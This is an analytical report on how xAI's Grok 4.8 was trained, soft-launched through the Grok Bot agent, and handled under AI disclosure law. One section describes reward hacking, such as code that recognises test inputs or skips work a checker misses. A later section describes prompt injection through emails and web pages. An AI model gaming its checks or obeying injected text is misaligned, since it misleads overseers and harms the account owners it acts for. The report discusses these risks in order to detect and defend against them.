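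The gap matters because the standard RL formula assumes that the trainer's own probabilities produced the attempts. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026), when the two sets of probabilities agree, the pushes on different tokens cancel on average if all the tokens have the same advantage. When the probabilities differ, a drift remains, so the model changes partly in response to rounding. The drift pulls the trainer's probabilities towards the engine's at points from which attempts tend to do well, and away from them at points from which attempts tend to do badly.

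Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to small numerical differences between the engine and the trainer. When two experts are almost tied for a token, such a difference can make the engine choose one and the trainer choose the other. One remedy, router replay, records the engine's choices and makes the trainer repeat them.

The model can also perform worse for customers after training ends, because RL improves it as the trainer calculates it, but customers use it as the inference engine calculates it. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this the deployment gap in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. Adjusting the trainer's formula cannot close this gap.

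### Correcting the updates

Importance sampling, the classic correction, multiplies an attempt's contribution by the trainer's probability for it divided by the engine's. An attempt twice as likely under the trainer as under the engine counts double, because the engine produces it half as often as the trainer would. Using the ratio for the whole attempt removes the bias, but a few attempts with very large ratios can then dominate the update.

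The effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² for weights *w*, measures this loss. If the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the effective share of the attempts is e^(−σ²). For the 10,000-token example above, σ is 1, and 1,000 attempts have an effective size of about 370. At 40,000 tokens, σ is 2, and the effective size falls to about 18. Developers therefore usually cap the ratios, discard attempts whose ratio is too high, or weight each token separately, all of which reintroduce some bias.

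Qi and colleagues compared the corrections on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They chose 1,460 maths problems that the model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should be able to reach nearly 100%. They ran each method in two RL frameworks.

| Method | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO in BF16, no correction for the mismatch | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
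| GRPO in BF16, capped ratio for each token | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| GRPO in BF16, ratio for the whole attempt, very high ratios discarded | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16 for both programs | 99% | Stable |

FP16 also has 16 bits, but it uses ten of them for the digits of a number where BF16 uses seven, so its steps are eight times finer. In a test that kept the weights fixed, it made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. It also avoids the extra pass through the model that these GRPO corrections need, which adds about a quarter to the compute needed for training. But FP16 cannot hold numbers above about 66,000, while BF16 can go beyond 10³⁸. Qi and colleagues concede that this smaller range could cause difficulties in very large models, and the largest they trained had 30 billion parameters. Switching to FP16 may therefore not be enough for a model with 2.5 trillion.

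Numerical precision may not fully explain the mismatch. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats it as a problem with how the trainer updates the model, and proposes changing the size of the updates during the run. In its experiments, importance sampling sometimes delayed a collapse without preventing it.

Li and colleagues found that the best correction depends on where the mismatch comes from. They trained a small model to solve number puzzles, in one case with an engine that used 8-bit numbers and in another with an engine that kept its original weights throughout the run. When the engine and the trainer matched closely, the model's accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5%. Score centering, one of the methods in the table, subtracts the drift directly.

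| Correction | Accuracy with an 8-bit engine | Accuracy with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling, capped | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Old weights did far more damage than numerical differences, and no correction fully repaired it. The paper's explanation is that numerical differences stay about the same size, while the lag grows with every update and causes errors that make the next lag larger. So the best remedy is to send the engine new weights sooner, which Li and colleagues do when the effective sample size falls below half.

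However, numerical differences may not always stay constant. Qi and colleagues saw the gap between programs with identical weights widen before a run collapsed. The two findings are compatible because Li and colleagues limited their runs to 40 steps to measure models that had not collapsed. A widening gap would be a useful early warning of collapse for xAI.

Later corrections are designed to separate harmless differences from suspicious ones. A disturbance that moves a probability from 50% to 52.5% would move a probability of 99% only to about 99.1%. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, 2026) therefore proposes a cap on the ratio that tightens as the model becomes more confident.

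### Would shared code close the gap?

A company that owns both programs can try to remove the numerical gap instead of correcting for it. xAI previously used JAX as the trainer and SGLang as the engine, and the developers of those projects chose their kernels for different purposes. xAI's engineers can now use the same kernels in both programs, add numbers in the same order, and change both together whenever the model changes.

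DeepSeek has done something close to this. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report on a later model, describes kernels that give bit-for-bit the same results in pretraining, post-training and inference, with very little loss of speed. They also make debugging easier, because any difference between programs that should agree exactly points to a fault. If the programs always differed slightly, a small bug could be mistaken for rounding error, and importance sampling might partly hide its effects.

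Writing both programs in C++ does not achieve this by itself. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain why two programs can produce different results even when they share kernels. An engine chooses among many kernels and settings based on the number of requests in the batch, because the fastest way to add up numbers for one user is not the fastest for a hundred. When the researchers changed only the load on SGLang, one model's final answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.

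RL adds another source of rounding differences, because the engine produces an attempt one token at a time while the trainer processes all its tokens together. Even if both use the same attention function, they group the earlier tokens differently before adding up the results. The number of chips also matters, because each chip adds up its own part first. If xAI trains on a large block of GPUs and runs each copy of the engine on a smaller one, identical source code will still round differently unless its engineers fix the order in which the chips' results are added.

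Nvidia's libraries are another obstacle. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library for matrix multiplication, can't give results that are independent of the batch. A C++ program that calls cuBLAS has the same limitation, so xAI would need other kernels for much of the arithmetic.

One fix is to use a single conservative kernel for everything, as SGLang's deterministic mode and a similar one in vLLM do. In Xin and colleagues' tests, these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the standard settings. Detent keeps the fast kernels but holds constant the few values through which the batch affects the choice between them, and it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. However, its best values depend on the traffic. In the worst case, settings tuned for one kind of traffic made another take more than four times as long as necessary.

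The researchers also used Detent for RL. With standard software, the trainer's and the engine's results matched exactly on only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens. With Detent, they matched on all of them. The team also repeated Qi and colleagues' test in BF16. The standard run's score fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, while the Detent run reached 0.843 and had not collapsed by step 600. Both runs used BF16, which suggests that the format does harm mainly by causing mismatches between the trainer and the engine. But the team did only one run of each kind, on a small model.

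On models of up to 70 billion parameters, Detent produced attempts at 84% to 92% of the standard speed. In the one-hour cycle above, the lower figure would add about nine minutes. The extra time is worthwhile if it prevents a failed run, but not if a well-chosen correction would have worked as well. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives some support for using a correction. It compared other methods with a system built to have no numerical mismatch, and found that carefully configured ordinary methods could follow that system closely.

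None of this required xAI to leave SGLang, since Detent works inside both SGLang and vLLM. Closing the gap is therefore a possible benefit of the rewrite but a weak reason for it, and Musk is not reported to have mentioned the mismatch. The rewrite may even have widened the gap, because engines built for speed tend to use fewer bits per number and adapt their kernels to each batch, both of which increase the mismatch. However xAI's engineers handled rounding, they still have to deal with old weights if the two programs run at the same time.

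### The length penalty in Grok 4.7

Reinforcement learning can still teach a model the wrong thing if the score is wrong, even when the trainer and engine match perfectly. For example, Musk said on 12 September that a length penalty may have made Grok 4.7 give up early on hard problems, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *马斯克宣布Gork 4.7延迟发布* (2026).

Developers have good reasons to penalise long answers. *Elongation*, an entry in an online guide to language models, explains that answers tend to grow during RL. Models that judge answers often score longer ones slightly higher. When a checker scores the final result instead, a longer chain of reasoning gives the model more chances to reach a correct one. Customers then wait longer and pay for more tokens, some of which contribute nothing.

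The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount λ for every token. Suppose that on a hard task the model can make a short attempt of 2,000 tokens, which succeeds 20% of the time, or a long one of 20,000 tokens, which succeeds 60% of the time. If a success is worth 1 point, the average scores are

short: 0.2 − 2,000λ

long: 0.6 − 20,000λ

They are equal when λ is 0.4/18,000, or about 0.000022. Above that, giving up early scores better.

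| Penalty per token | Average score, short attempt | Average score, long attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.00001 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 0.000022 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.00003 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

(These are assumed figures. xAI has not published the penalty or its formula.)

The model may stop checking its work even sooner. If a check takes 3,000 tokens and raises the chance of success by five percentage points, it increases the model's expected reward only when λ is below 0.000017. This would fit IT之家's report that Grok 4.7 also skipped careful checks.

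The problem is worse on tasks where every attempt fails. The model would learn nothing from these tasks without a penalty, but a penalty of 0.00003 per token gives a failed attempt of 2,000 tokens a score of −0.06 and one of 20,000 tokens a score of −0.60. GRPO compares the two and gives the shorter failure a positive advantage, which trains the model to fail quickly on the hardest tasks.

Finding one penalty that suits every task is also difficult. On an easy task, where a 2,000-token answer succeeds 90% of the time and a 20,000-token answer 95%, a developer would want the short answer, which requires a penalty above 0.0000028 per token. On a very hard task, where a 100,000-token answer succeeds 30% of the time and a 2,000-token answer never does, the long answer scores better only if the penalty is below 0.0000031. Only the narrow range between those two values works for both tasks.

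Developers can instead allow more tokens for harder tasks, or subtract the penalty only from successful attempts. In the first example, the second method raises the penalty at which giving up becomes the better strategy from 0.000022 to about 0.000034. More importantly, it stops short failures from scoring better than long ones.

xAI seems to have dealt with the fault at least partly. When it released Grok 4.7 on 21 September, SpaceXAI wrote that the model worked longer on difficult tasks and checked its work more carefully. The announcement doesn't mention the penalty. Nine days is short for repeating a long RL run, so xAI probably continued from a saved copy with a lighter penalty, though it could have changed other things as well.

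### What rising scores show

EconoTimes reports that Musk said in November that Grok 4.8's evaluation scores were improving during RL. If so, the new trainer and engine worked together well enough for the model to learn something, since a badly broken pair would more likely have produced flat or falling scores. His statement is some evidence for the software as well as the model, but how much depends on which scores he meant.

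The training score, which RL is designed to raise, is the weakest evidence because it can rise while the model succeeds less often. In the example above, with a penalty of 0.00003, a model that switches from long to short attempts raises its average score from 0.00 to 0.14 but lowers its success rate from 60% to 20%.

A separate set of test tasks is better, but the average score can still mislead. Suppose 90% of the tasks are easy, and the model improves from 80% to 90% on those but falls from 60% to 20% on the hard ones. Its overall score rises from 78% to 83%.

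Scores can also rise through reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the developer wanted. A coding agent might write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. An agent rewarded for fast kernels might skip part of the calculation if the checker doesn't detect the omission. In a milder case, a model writes longer answers because a model judge scores them higher. If the evaluation uses the same kind of checker as the training, it has the same weaknesses, and hacking raises both scores. Developers can detect this by reading successful attempts and by using checkers that were not used in training.

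Tuning to tests produces the same sign, even if the model uses no tricks. Developers can choose RL tasks that closely resemble a benchmark, or keep whichever saved copy of the model scores best. Keeping the best copy can seem to improve the model through chance alone. If a model answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time, and developers test ten copies with the same ability, the best will score about 58% on average. Without named tests, outsiders can't check Musk's statement that Grok's developers don't tune for leaderboards.

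Rising scores also don't guarantee that the run will end well. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the uncorrected runs improved for a while before they collapsed, so an early report of rising scores would have been accurate.

xAI's earlier models give some reason for caution and some for confidence. Reviewers of Grok 4 in 2025 thought that its launch results flattered it. Every's *Vibe Check Grok 4 Aced Its Exams* found early signs that xAI had fitted it too closely to benchmarks, and *Grok 4 Various Things* called the benchmarks misleading and the model merely okay.

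Grok 4.5 is a more recent and more encouraging precedent. In June 2026, Musk said RL was steadily improving the model, which reportedly rivalled Anthropic's Claude Opus, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) then gave it 1543 points on GDPval-AA v2, a test of agentic work, against 1600 for Claude Opus 4.8. Read in the usual way, these scores mean Grok 4.5 would win about 42% of direct comparisons, so "rivalled" was only slightly generous. To tell how much RL contributed, we would also need the same model's score from before RL began.

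## Releasing Grok 4.8 to some Grok Bot users first

Developers choose the RL tasks and most of the tests, so a model can do well on all of them and still fail at something they didn't think of. Companies often give a new model to a few customers first to find such failures. xAI chose Grok Bot users for Grok 4.8, which adds risk because Grok Bot can spend its users' money and send messages for them.

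### What Grok Bot can do

Grok Bot began as an internal prototype, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026). When the beta opened on 11 August, only SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium subscribers could use it. Ten days later, SpaceXAI added the SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and standard Cursor Teams plans, while larger companies could join a waiting list (*Grok Bot is now included with more plans*, 2026).

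A customer sends a Bot a message, and the Bot does the job on a computer in the cloud, so it can keep working after the customer shuts down their own machine. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok Bot*, the cloud computer has a browser, a file system and a terminal, and keeps its files and logins between jobs. All of a customer's Bots share one cloud computer. With permission, they can also run commands on the customer's own computer.

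A Bot signs in to a customer's apps as the customer, so Gmail or QuickBooks treats its actions as the customer's. SpaceXAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* explains that the software fills in saved passwords without showing them to the model. Payment cards get less protection, because in the Grok Bot app the model can see a saved card's number and security code and can pay at a checkout without asking for approval each time.

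The jobs that SpaceXAI advertises include handling routine refunds, buying a web domain, booking repair jobs and clearing an inbox.

### Which model answers a request

Customers can't choose the model. The app sends each request to Cursor's servers, which select one. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot security*, updated on 23 November, the model may be xAI's or another company's, and the mix can change over time. In October, Musk planned to use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for some Bot tasks, which fits this arrangement. The usage pages list all of this activity as Grok Bot usage, without breaking it down by model.

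Programming is an exception. A Bot can start separate coding agents in the customer's Cursor account. According to the answer to HarryMunro's Cursor forum post, *Query about Grok Bot Cursor Agent Usage and Model Selection*, these agents use the default model in the customer's settings unless the customer tells the Bot to use another.

Grok 4.8 may be more than one model. *Grok 4.8* (Schock, 2026) cites a report by the website TestingCatalog on comments Musk made in early October. He reportedly said that most Bot requests were simple and that an especially fast variant of Grok 4.8 would answer them. How xAI makes this variant is unknown. It could be a smaller model trained to imitate the large one, or the large one given less time to reason.

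Early impressions of Grok 4.8 are therefore hard to interpret. A Bot user who finds the new model quick but shallow may have used the fast variant, or may still have been using Grok 4.7. A Grok 4.8 label in the app would resolve this, but nothing in xAI's documentation suggests there will be one.

xAI can also misjudge a model if it assigns requests by difficulty. Suppose that 80% of requests are simple, and that Grok 4.7 completes 90% of the simple ones and 50% of the hard ones, or 82% overall. If a new variant receives only simple requests and completes 90% of them, it appears to be eight points better than Grok 4.7, although the two do equally well on simple requests. For a fair test, xAI has to assign similar requests to the two models at random.

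### The steps of a staged release

A developer usually starts with its own staff, because they can report faults in detail and any mistakes stay inside the company. IANS reported that Grok 4.5 entered private testing at SpaceX and Tesla on 28 June 2026, ten days before its release. xAI's customer service is also a demanding internal user of Grok Bot. According to a news list on the page for SpaceXSI's *Grok Voice 3.0*, the company combined its support operation with Cursor's and rebuilt it around Grok Bot in September.

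The next step is often called shadow testing. The old model keeps answering customers while the new one receives copies of the same requests, and engineers study the new model's answers without showing them to customers. This is safe and simple for a chatbot, though the company pays to run two models.

An agent is harder to test in this way because the copy being tested must not actually send emails or pay bills. Engineers can give the new model a duplicate of the customer's computer, or replay the results that the old model's actions produced. Replay works only until the new model takes a different action from the old one. If the old model opened an invoice and the new one searches the inbox first, engineers have no recorded search result to give it.

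The company then sends a small share of real traffic to the new model, perhaps 1%. It should pick the users at random, since volunteers tend to be more skilled and more forgiving than other customers. It should also keep each user on the same model throughout. Bots remember earlier jobs and share files, so if each request went to a randomly chosen model, Grok 4.8 could end up working on a spreadsheet that Grok 4.7 had half finished, and the company could blame Grok 4.8 for Grok 4.7's errors. If a team shares a Bot, the whole team needs to be on the same model.

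In a blind comparison, users judge the models without knowing which is which. A chatbot can show two answers side by side in random order and ask which is better, but an agent working in a real account can't do the same job twice without repeating actions such as refunds. xAI could instead ask Bot users to compare two drafts or plans, or give different users different models and compare how often their jobs succeed.

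The company raises the share in steps if the results are good and returns everyone to the old model if they are bad. It should decide in advance which results would count as bad, because people who have spent months on a model will be tempted to explain away its failures. Withdrawing an agent is also less complete than withdrawing a chatbot, because going back to the old model doesn't undo the emails the agent sent, and anything it wrote to a Bot's memory can still influence the old model.

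### The silent release of Grok 4.1

xAI followed several of these steps with Grok 4.1 in November 2025. Over two weeks, from 1 to 14 November, it ran preliminary builds of the model on a growing share of traffic to grok.com, X and its mobile apps, as The Tech Outlook's *Grok 4.1 Rolls Out to All Users on Grok.com* (2025) describes. Users did not know that the model had changed. Musk announced the release on 17 November.

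According to *Elon Musk Hails Major Leap Forward With Grok 4.1 Update* (Kumaresan, 2025), Grok 4.1 won 64.78% of the blind comparisons xAI ran on live traffic during those two weeks. Tom's Guide's *Grok 4.1 has arrived* puts the figure at about 65% and identifies the losing model as Grok 4.0.

A preference of nearly two to one is large, and it came from people's own requests rather than from a benchmark the model might have seen in training. But the press accounts do not mention how many comparisons xAI ran, how it counted ties, or whether the figure describes the final model or an average over the preliminary builds. Two decimal places are certainly too many. With 5,000 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points either way, and xAI would need roughly 350 million comparisons to be confident of the second decimal.

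The result also depends on what users were judging. xAI presented Grok 4.1 as more emotionally aware and better at conversation, and a reader can judge those qualities from a single answer. Factual accuracy is harder to see, and even for a chatbot, xAI measured it separately instead of relying on votes alone. It reported that the rate of false statements fell from roughly 12% to 4.22% for the version that answers without extended reasoning.

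### How many sessions a test needs

If two models are equally good, each vote is like a coin toss, and the new model will often win 51% or 52% of the votes by luck. Statisticians usually accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference that does not exist, and ask for an 80% chance of detecting one that does. If users really prefer the new model by a margin of *d* over 50%, the number of comparisons needed is about

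*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / *d*² = 1.96 / *d*²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two thresholds, and 0.25 is the variance of a coin toss. (That 1.96 appears again at the end is a coincidence.)

| Share of users who really prefer the new model | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 64.78% | 90 |

A gain as large as Grok 4.1's would therefore show up within about an hour on a busy service. A small gain would take much longer to detect, because halving the gain quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

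The formula assumes that the votes are independent, which they often aren't. If each user votes ten times and one user's votes have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the company needs 1.9 times as many votes, or about 9,300, to detect a 52% preference. The formula also assumes that the company looks at the result only once. If it checks every day for two weeks and stops as soon as the new model seems ahead or behind, the chance of a false result rises from 5% to roughly 20%. Testing several variants also raises the chance of a false result. If five variants are all exactly as good as the old model, the chance that at least one passes as better is about 12%.

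Comparing the models on bot jobs that can't be done twice requires more data, because each user provides a result for only one model. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 80% to 82% takes about 6,000 jobs on each model.

Rare harms call for a different calculation. If a harm occurs in a share *p* of sessions, the chance of seeing no case in *n* sessions is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

This falls to 5% when *np* is 3. To rule out, with 95% confidence, a harm that occurs in more than 1 in 10,000 sessions, the company needs 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 sessions with no cases. If one case occurs, it needs about 47,000 sessions in all. If no harm occurred in the 4,900 sessions that were enough to detect a 52% preference, the company could rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,600.

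The test is also hard for a good model to pass. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, the model has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 sessions without a case. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the model is too dangerous, and the company may have to keep testing until it has enough sessions to tell.

Strictly speaking, the count of clean sessions restarts whenever the developer changes the model. If xAI continues RL during the soft rollout and releases a better version each week, last week's clean sessions show little about the new version's rare faults. xAI would need more than 2,100 sessions a day to collect 30,000 on one version within two weeks. It may well have that many, but it has not disclosed how many people were in the test.

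### Why votes are not enough for an agent

Users can vote only on what they notice. In the launch announcement, SpaceXAI quotes Bennett, an xAI employee in sales, who praises Grok Bot for doing a routine "without me verifying and reviewing". If the Bot updated the wrong customer's record, Bennett would probably find out weeks later, if at all, and would meanwhile rate it highly. People who are affected by the Bot's mistakes but don't use it, such as someone who receives a wrong invoice, can't vote.

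Votes also give every session the same weight. Suppose Grok 4.8 saves users a dollar's worth of time per session compared with Grok 4.7, but makes a wrong payment of $20,000 in one session out of 10,000. The wrong payments cost an average of $2 per session, so users lose more than they gain. Yet the other 9,999 sessions go well, so the new model would clearly win the vote. If xAI trains on such votes, the model may also learn to look successful, as Williams and colleagues found with simulated users.

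A separate model, Auto Review, gives Grok Bot some protection against harmful actions. It checks what a Bot is about to do and either lets it proceed or refers the decision to the customer. It is on by default, but individual customers can turn it off unless their administrator requires it. SpaceXAI says Auto Review doesn't cover changes to a Bot's memory or most settings changes, and recommends using other limits alongside it.

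Customers can also press "Always allow", which saves a rule that lets similar actions run without asking. The rule belongs to the customer's account rather than to a model, so a customer who pressed the button after watching Grok 4.7 send fifty correct emails has, in effect, given Grok 4.8 the same permission. The customer can't refuse the new model and may never learn of the switch. xAI could reduce this risk by asking for confirmation again when it moves a customer to a new model, though customers would probably find that annoying.

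A web page or email can contain text written to make the Bot do something its owner never asked for. This is called prompt injection. SpaceXAI marks outside text as untrusted when presenting it to the model, but concedes that its defences do not eliminate the risk. Thousands of ordinary sessions may contain no such attack, so testers would learn little from them about how Grok 4.8 responds to one, even if nothing went wrong. Testers have to plant attacks in test accounts and count how many succeed.

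xAI can get better evidence than votes from the product itself. When a customer presses "Deny" on a proposed action, xAI has a direct record of something the model should not have tried. It can compare how often this happens with each model, and how often customers cancel a payment or restore a deleted file soon after a Bot acts. With customers' consent, it could also check a random sample of completed jobs against the original requests to find faults that nobody reported.

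Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* make customers responsible for a Bot's actions, including unintended ones, unless the provider's gross negligence or wilful misconduct directly caused the loss. They also warn that approvals and automatic reviews may miss harmful actions and cannot reverse completed ones. Such terms are common for software, but they are less suited to a soft rollout, in which customers may be testing an unfinished model without knowing it.

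### What happened after 10 November

Some Grok Bot users seem to have received Grok 4.8, as Musk had promised. Big Hat Group wrote on 29 November, citing two smaller news sites, that testers were trying several variants of Grok 4.8 through Grok Bot. Schock also reports several variants in beta and adds that it is unclear which xAI intends to release widely. Neither says when access began, so we don't know whether xAI released the model to these users in the week Musk promised.

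Grok Bot also changed at the same time. On 12 November, 钛媒体's *Grok Bot大升级，AI同事开始抢活干* reported the launch of Grok Bot 1.0, whose Bots look for work on their own, join team meetings and remember how colleagues like to work. By the end of the month xAI had released version 1.3.0, which lets a Bot on Slack hand a job to another Bot. If users liked Grok Bot better in late November than in October, the new features could be the reason. xAI can separate their effect from the new model's by giving some users the new features with the old model. Grok 4.7 would be a strong baseline, since SpaceXAI trained it to work with the software that runs Grok Bot.

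Musk said one to two weeks of polishing would follow the soft rollout, according to Schock. If access began by 15 November, as promised, the polishing should have ended between 22 and 29 November. As of 6 December, xAI had still not announced a general release.

The delay alone is weak evidence of trouble. xAI may have found a fault during the limited release and taken extra time to fix it, which is what such a release is for. The test may also have started late, or xAI may have decided that a model with access to real accounts needed more than two weeks. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

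xAI's release notes for developers offer the firmest evidence about general availability. As of 6 December, the newest text model in them was still Grok 4.7. This shows that programmers could not yet order Grok 4.8 by name. It does not show that Bot users lacked it, because Grok Bot selects its own models and xAI can add one there without offering it to developers.

The latest rumoured date is Wednesday 9 December. A teaser image with a large, pale "9" in its upper right corner circulated on X, and the person who posted it took the number as a hint at the date. TestingCatalog reported this reading. Schock looked for independent support and found none, and xAI has not confirmed the date.

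## Safety testing and disclosure before release

Since January 2026, California has required AI developers to publish safety information by the day they deploy a new frontier model. By 6 December xAI appeared to have published none for Grok 4.8, although the model had probably been available to some Grok Bot users for at least a week. Whether xAI was late depends on how much computing power was used to develop the model and on what "deploy" means in the law.

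### Does the California law apply?

The law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces its text. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used for pretraining, fine-tuning and RL. Its heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, as SpaceX did.

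Grok 4.8 may not exceed the threshold. The pretraining example above comes to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the later stages would have to add more than twice that number to exceed the threshold. Grok 4.8 could well have used more, but xAI has not published the figures needed to calculate the total. If the model falls below the threshold, SB 53 does not require xAI to report on it. The company probably would not rely on this, though, because its *Trust & Safety* page promises detailed model cards for "each of our frontier models".

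For models above the threshold, the developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new model or a substantially modified one. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A model card containing this information meets the requirement.

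SB 53 does not set a safety standard that a model must pass. It also concerns only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In such an incident, the model must have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. This definition does not cover a Bot that pays the wrong supplier $20,000.

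### Staff, invited testers and Bot users

The law defines "deploy" as making a frontier model "available to a third party" to run, change, copy or build into other software. The definition excludes access that a developer gives "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

Testing by xAI's own staff is not deployment, because employees are not a third party. Tesla's staff also tried Grok 4.5 before its release, and their case is harder because Tesla is a separate company. The exclusion still applies if they had the model mainly to test it. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

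Invited testers are third parties, and the exclusion fits them well. According to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), xAI gave outside evaluators a version of Grok 4.6 without the usual restrictions so that they could check its hacking ability. The main purpose of that access was clearly evaluation.

xAI can reasonably argue that the exclusion still applies to access for paying Grok Bot users. The wording concerns why the developer gives access, and xAI had several variants in beta and Musk planned further polishing, which suggests that the model was still in development. A strict reading could also discourage small trials, which are safer than giving a new model to everyone at once.

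On the other hand, these customers pay for the product and use it for their own work. They did not apply to test Grok 4.8, cannot choose it and may not know they have it. Developers learn from their users after every release. If that were enough to count as evaluation, the word "primary" would mean very little, and a company could call any release an evaluation and publish nothing.

The second argument looks stronger for subscribers whose Bots work in real accounts. xAI would have a better case if those users had signed up for a test, known which version they had and agreed to report on it. No court appears to have ruled on the question. xAI could have avoided the dispute by publishing a card on the first day, since the law requires only summaries and allows developers to redact trade secrets.

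### Other rules and pledges

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Even the example above exceeds that. Since August 2025, developers of new models in this category have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. The Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. If xAI's soft rollout included customers in the EU, the company would find it harder to describe the rollout as testing there than in California.

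New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that asks developers to give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before broader release. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary. Lawfare argued in October that it amounts to licensing, because the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. It is not publicly known whether the government has had early access to Grok 4.8.

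SpaceX also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September. Reuters reported on 3 December that SpaceX and five other companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so xAI could release Grok 4.8 to everyone before auditors have any standards to apply.

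### What xAI promises to test

xAI's own commitments are in its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. In the current version, which took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) calls safety evaluations "a precondition for release of our models for public use". They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation. But the framework speaks of evaluations before "wider deployment", which leaves room for a limited release first. It also contains no test for when a model counts as substantially modified. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they decide this, and the answer matters if Bot users receive a new build every week.

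Under the previous version of its framework, xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers with and without pressure to lie (xAI, 2025). The June version drops both limits and refers to "risk tiers" without giving figures or a reason for the change. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework. xAI may have published one separately.

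The old limits were not very demanding. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the watchdog blog ailabwatch argued in 2025 that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe, and said xAI had not replied. Grok 4.5 later lied in only 0.67% of cases on a corrected version of the test, which gives lower scores because it excludes obvious role-play. A limit of 50% would hardly have constrained it. A company can also reasonably argue that fixed limits go out of date as tests change.

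Outsiders need the numerical thresholds to check whether a model passed. The Grok 4.6 card says the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but the public framework does not include those thresholds.

xAI worries about excessive caution as well. In a statement on biosafety, SpaceXAI calls the refusal of routine biological work a risk "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use", because it hampers people who detect outbreaks. This is a fair concern, and it makes tests of harmless requests as necessary as tests of harmful ones.

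### Which models had a card at release

| Model | Release | Date on the model card |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025, after two weeks on live traffic | 17 November 2025 |
| Grok 4.20 | In use in early 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | No card apparent |
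| Grok 4.8 | Limited release in November 2026 | No card apparent |

The delay for Grok 4 drew criticism. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) contrasted it with Musk's long-standing warnings about AI. xAI published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and the first version of the framework about six weeks after releasing the model. Later that August, xAI broke the terms of its new policy by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, according to *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (Drew), which cites company documents.

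xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) bears the date of the public announcement, but by then preliminary builds had been answering ordinary users for two weeks. SB 53 was not yet in force. If xAI did the same today, it would face the same question about the word "deploy" as it does with Grok 4.8.

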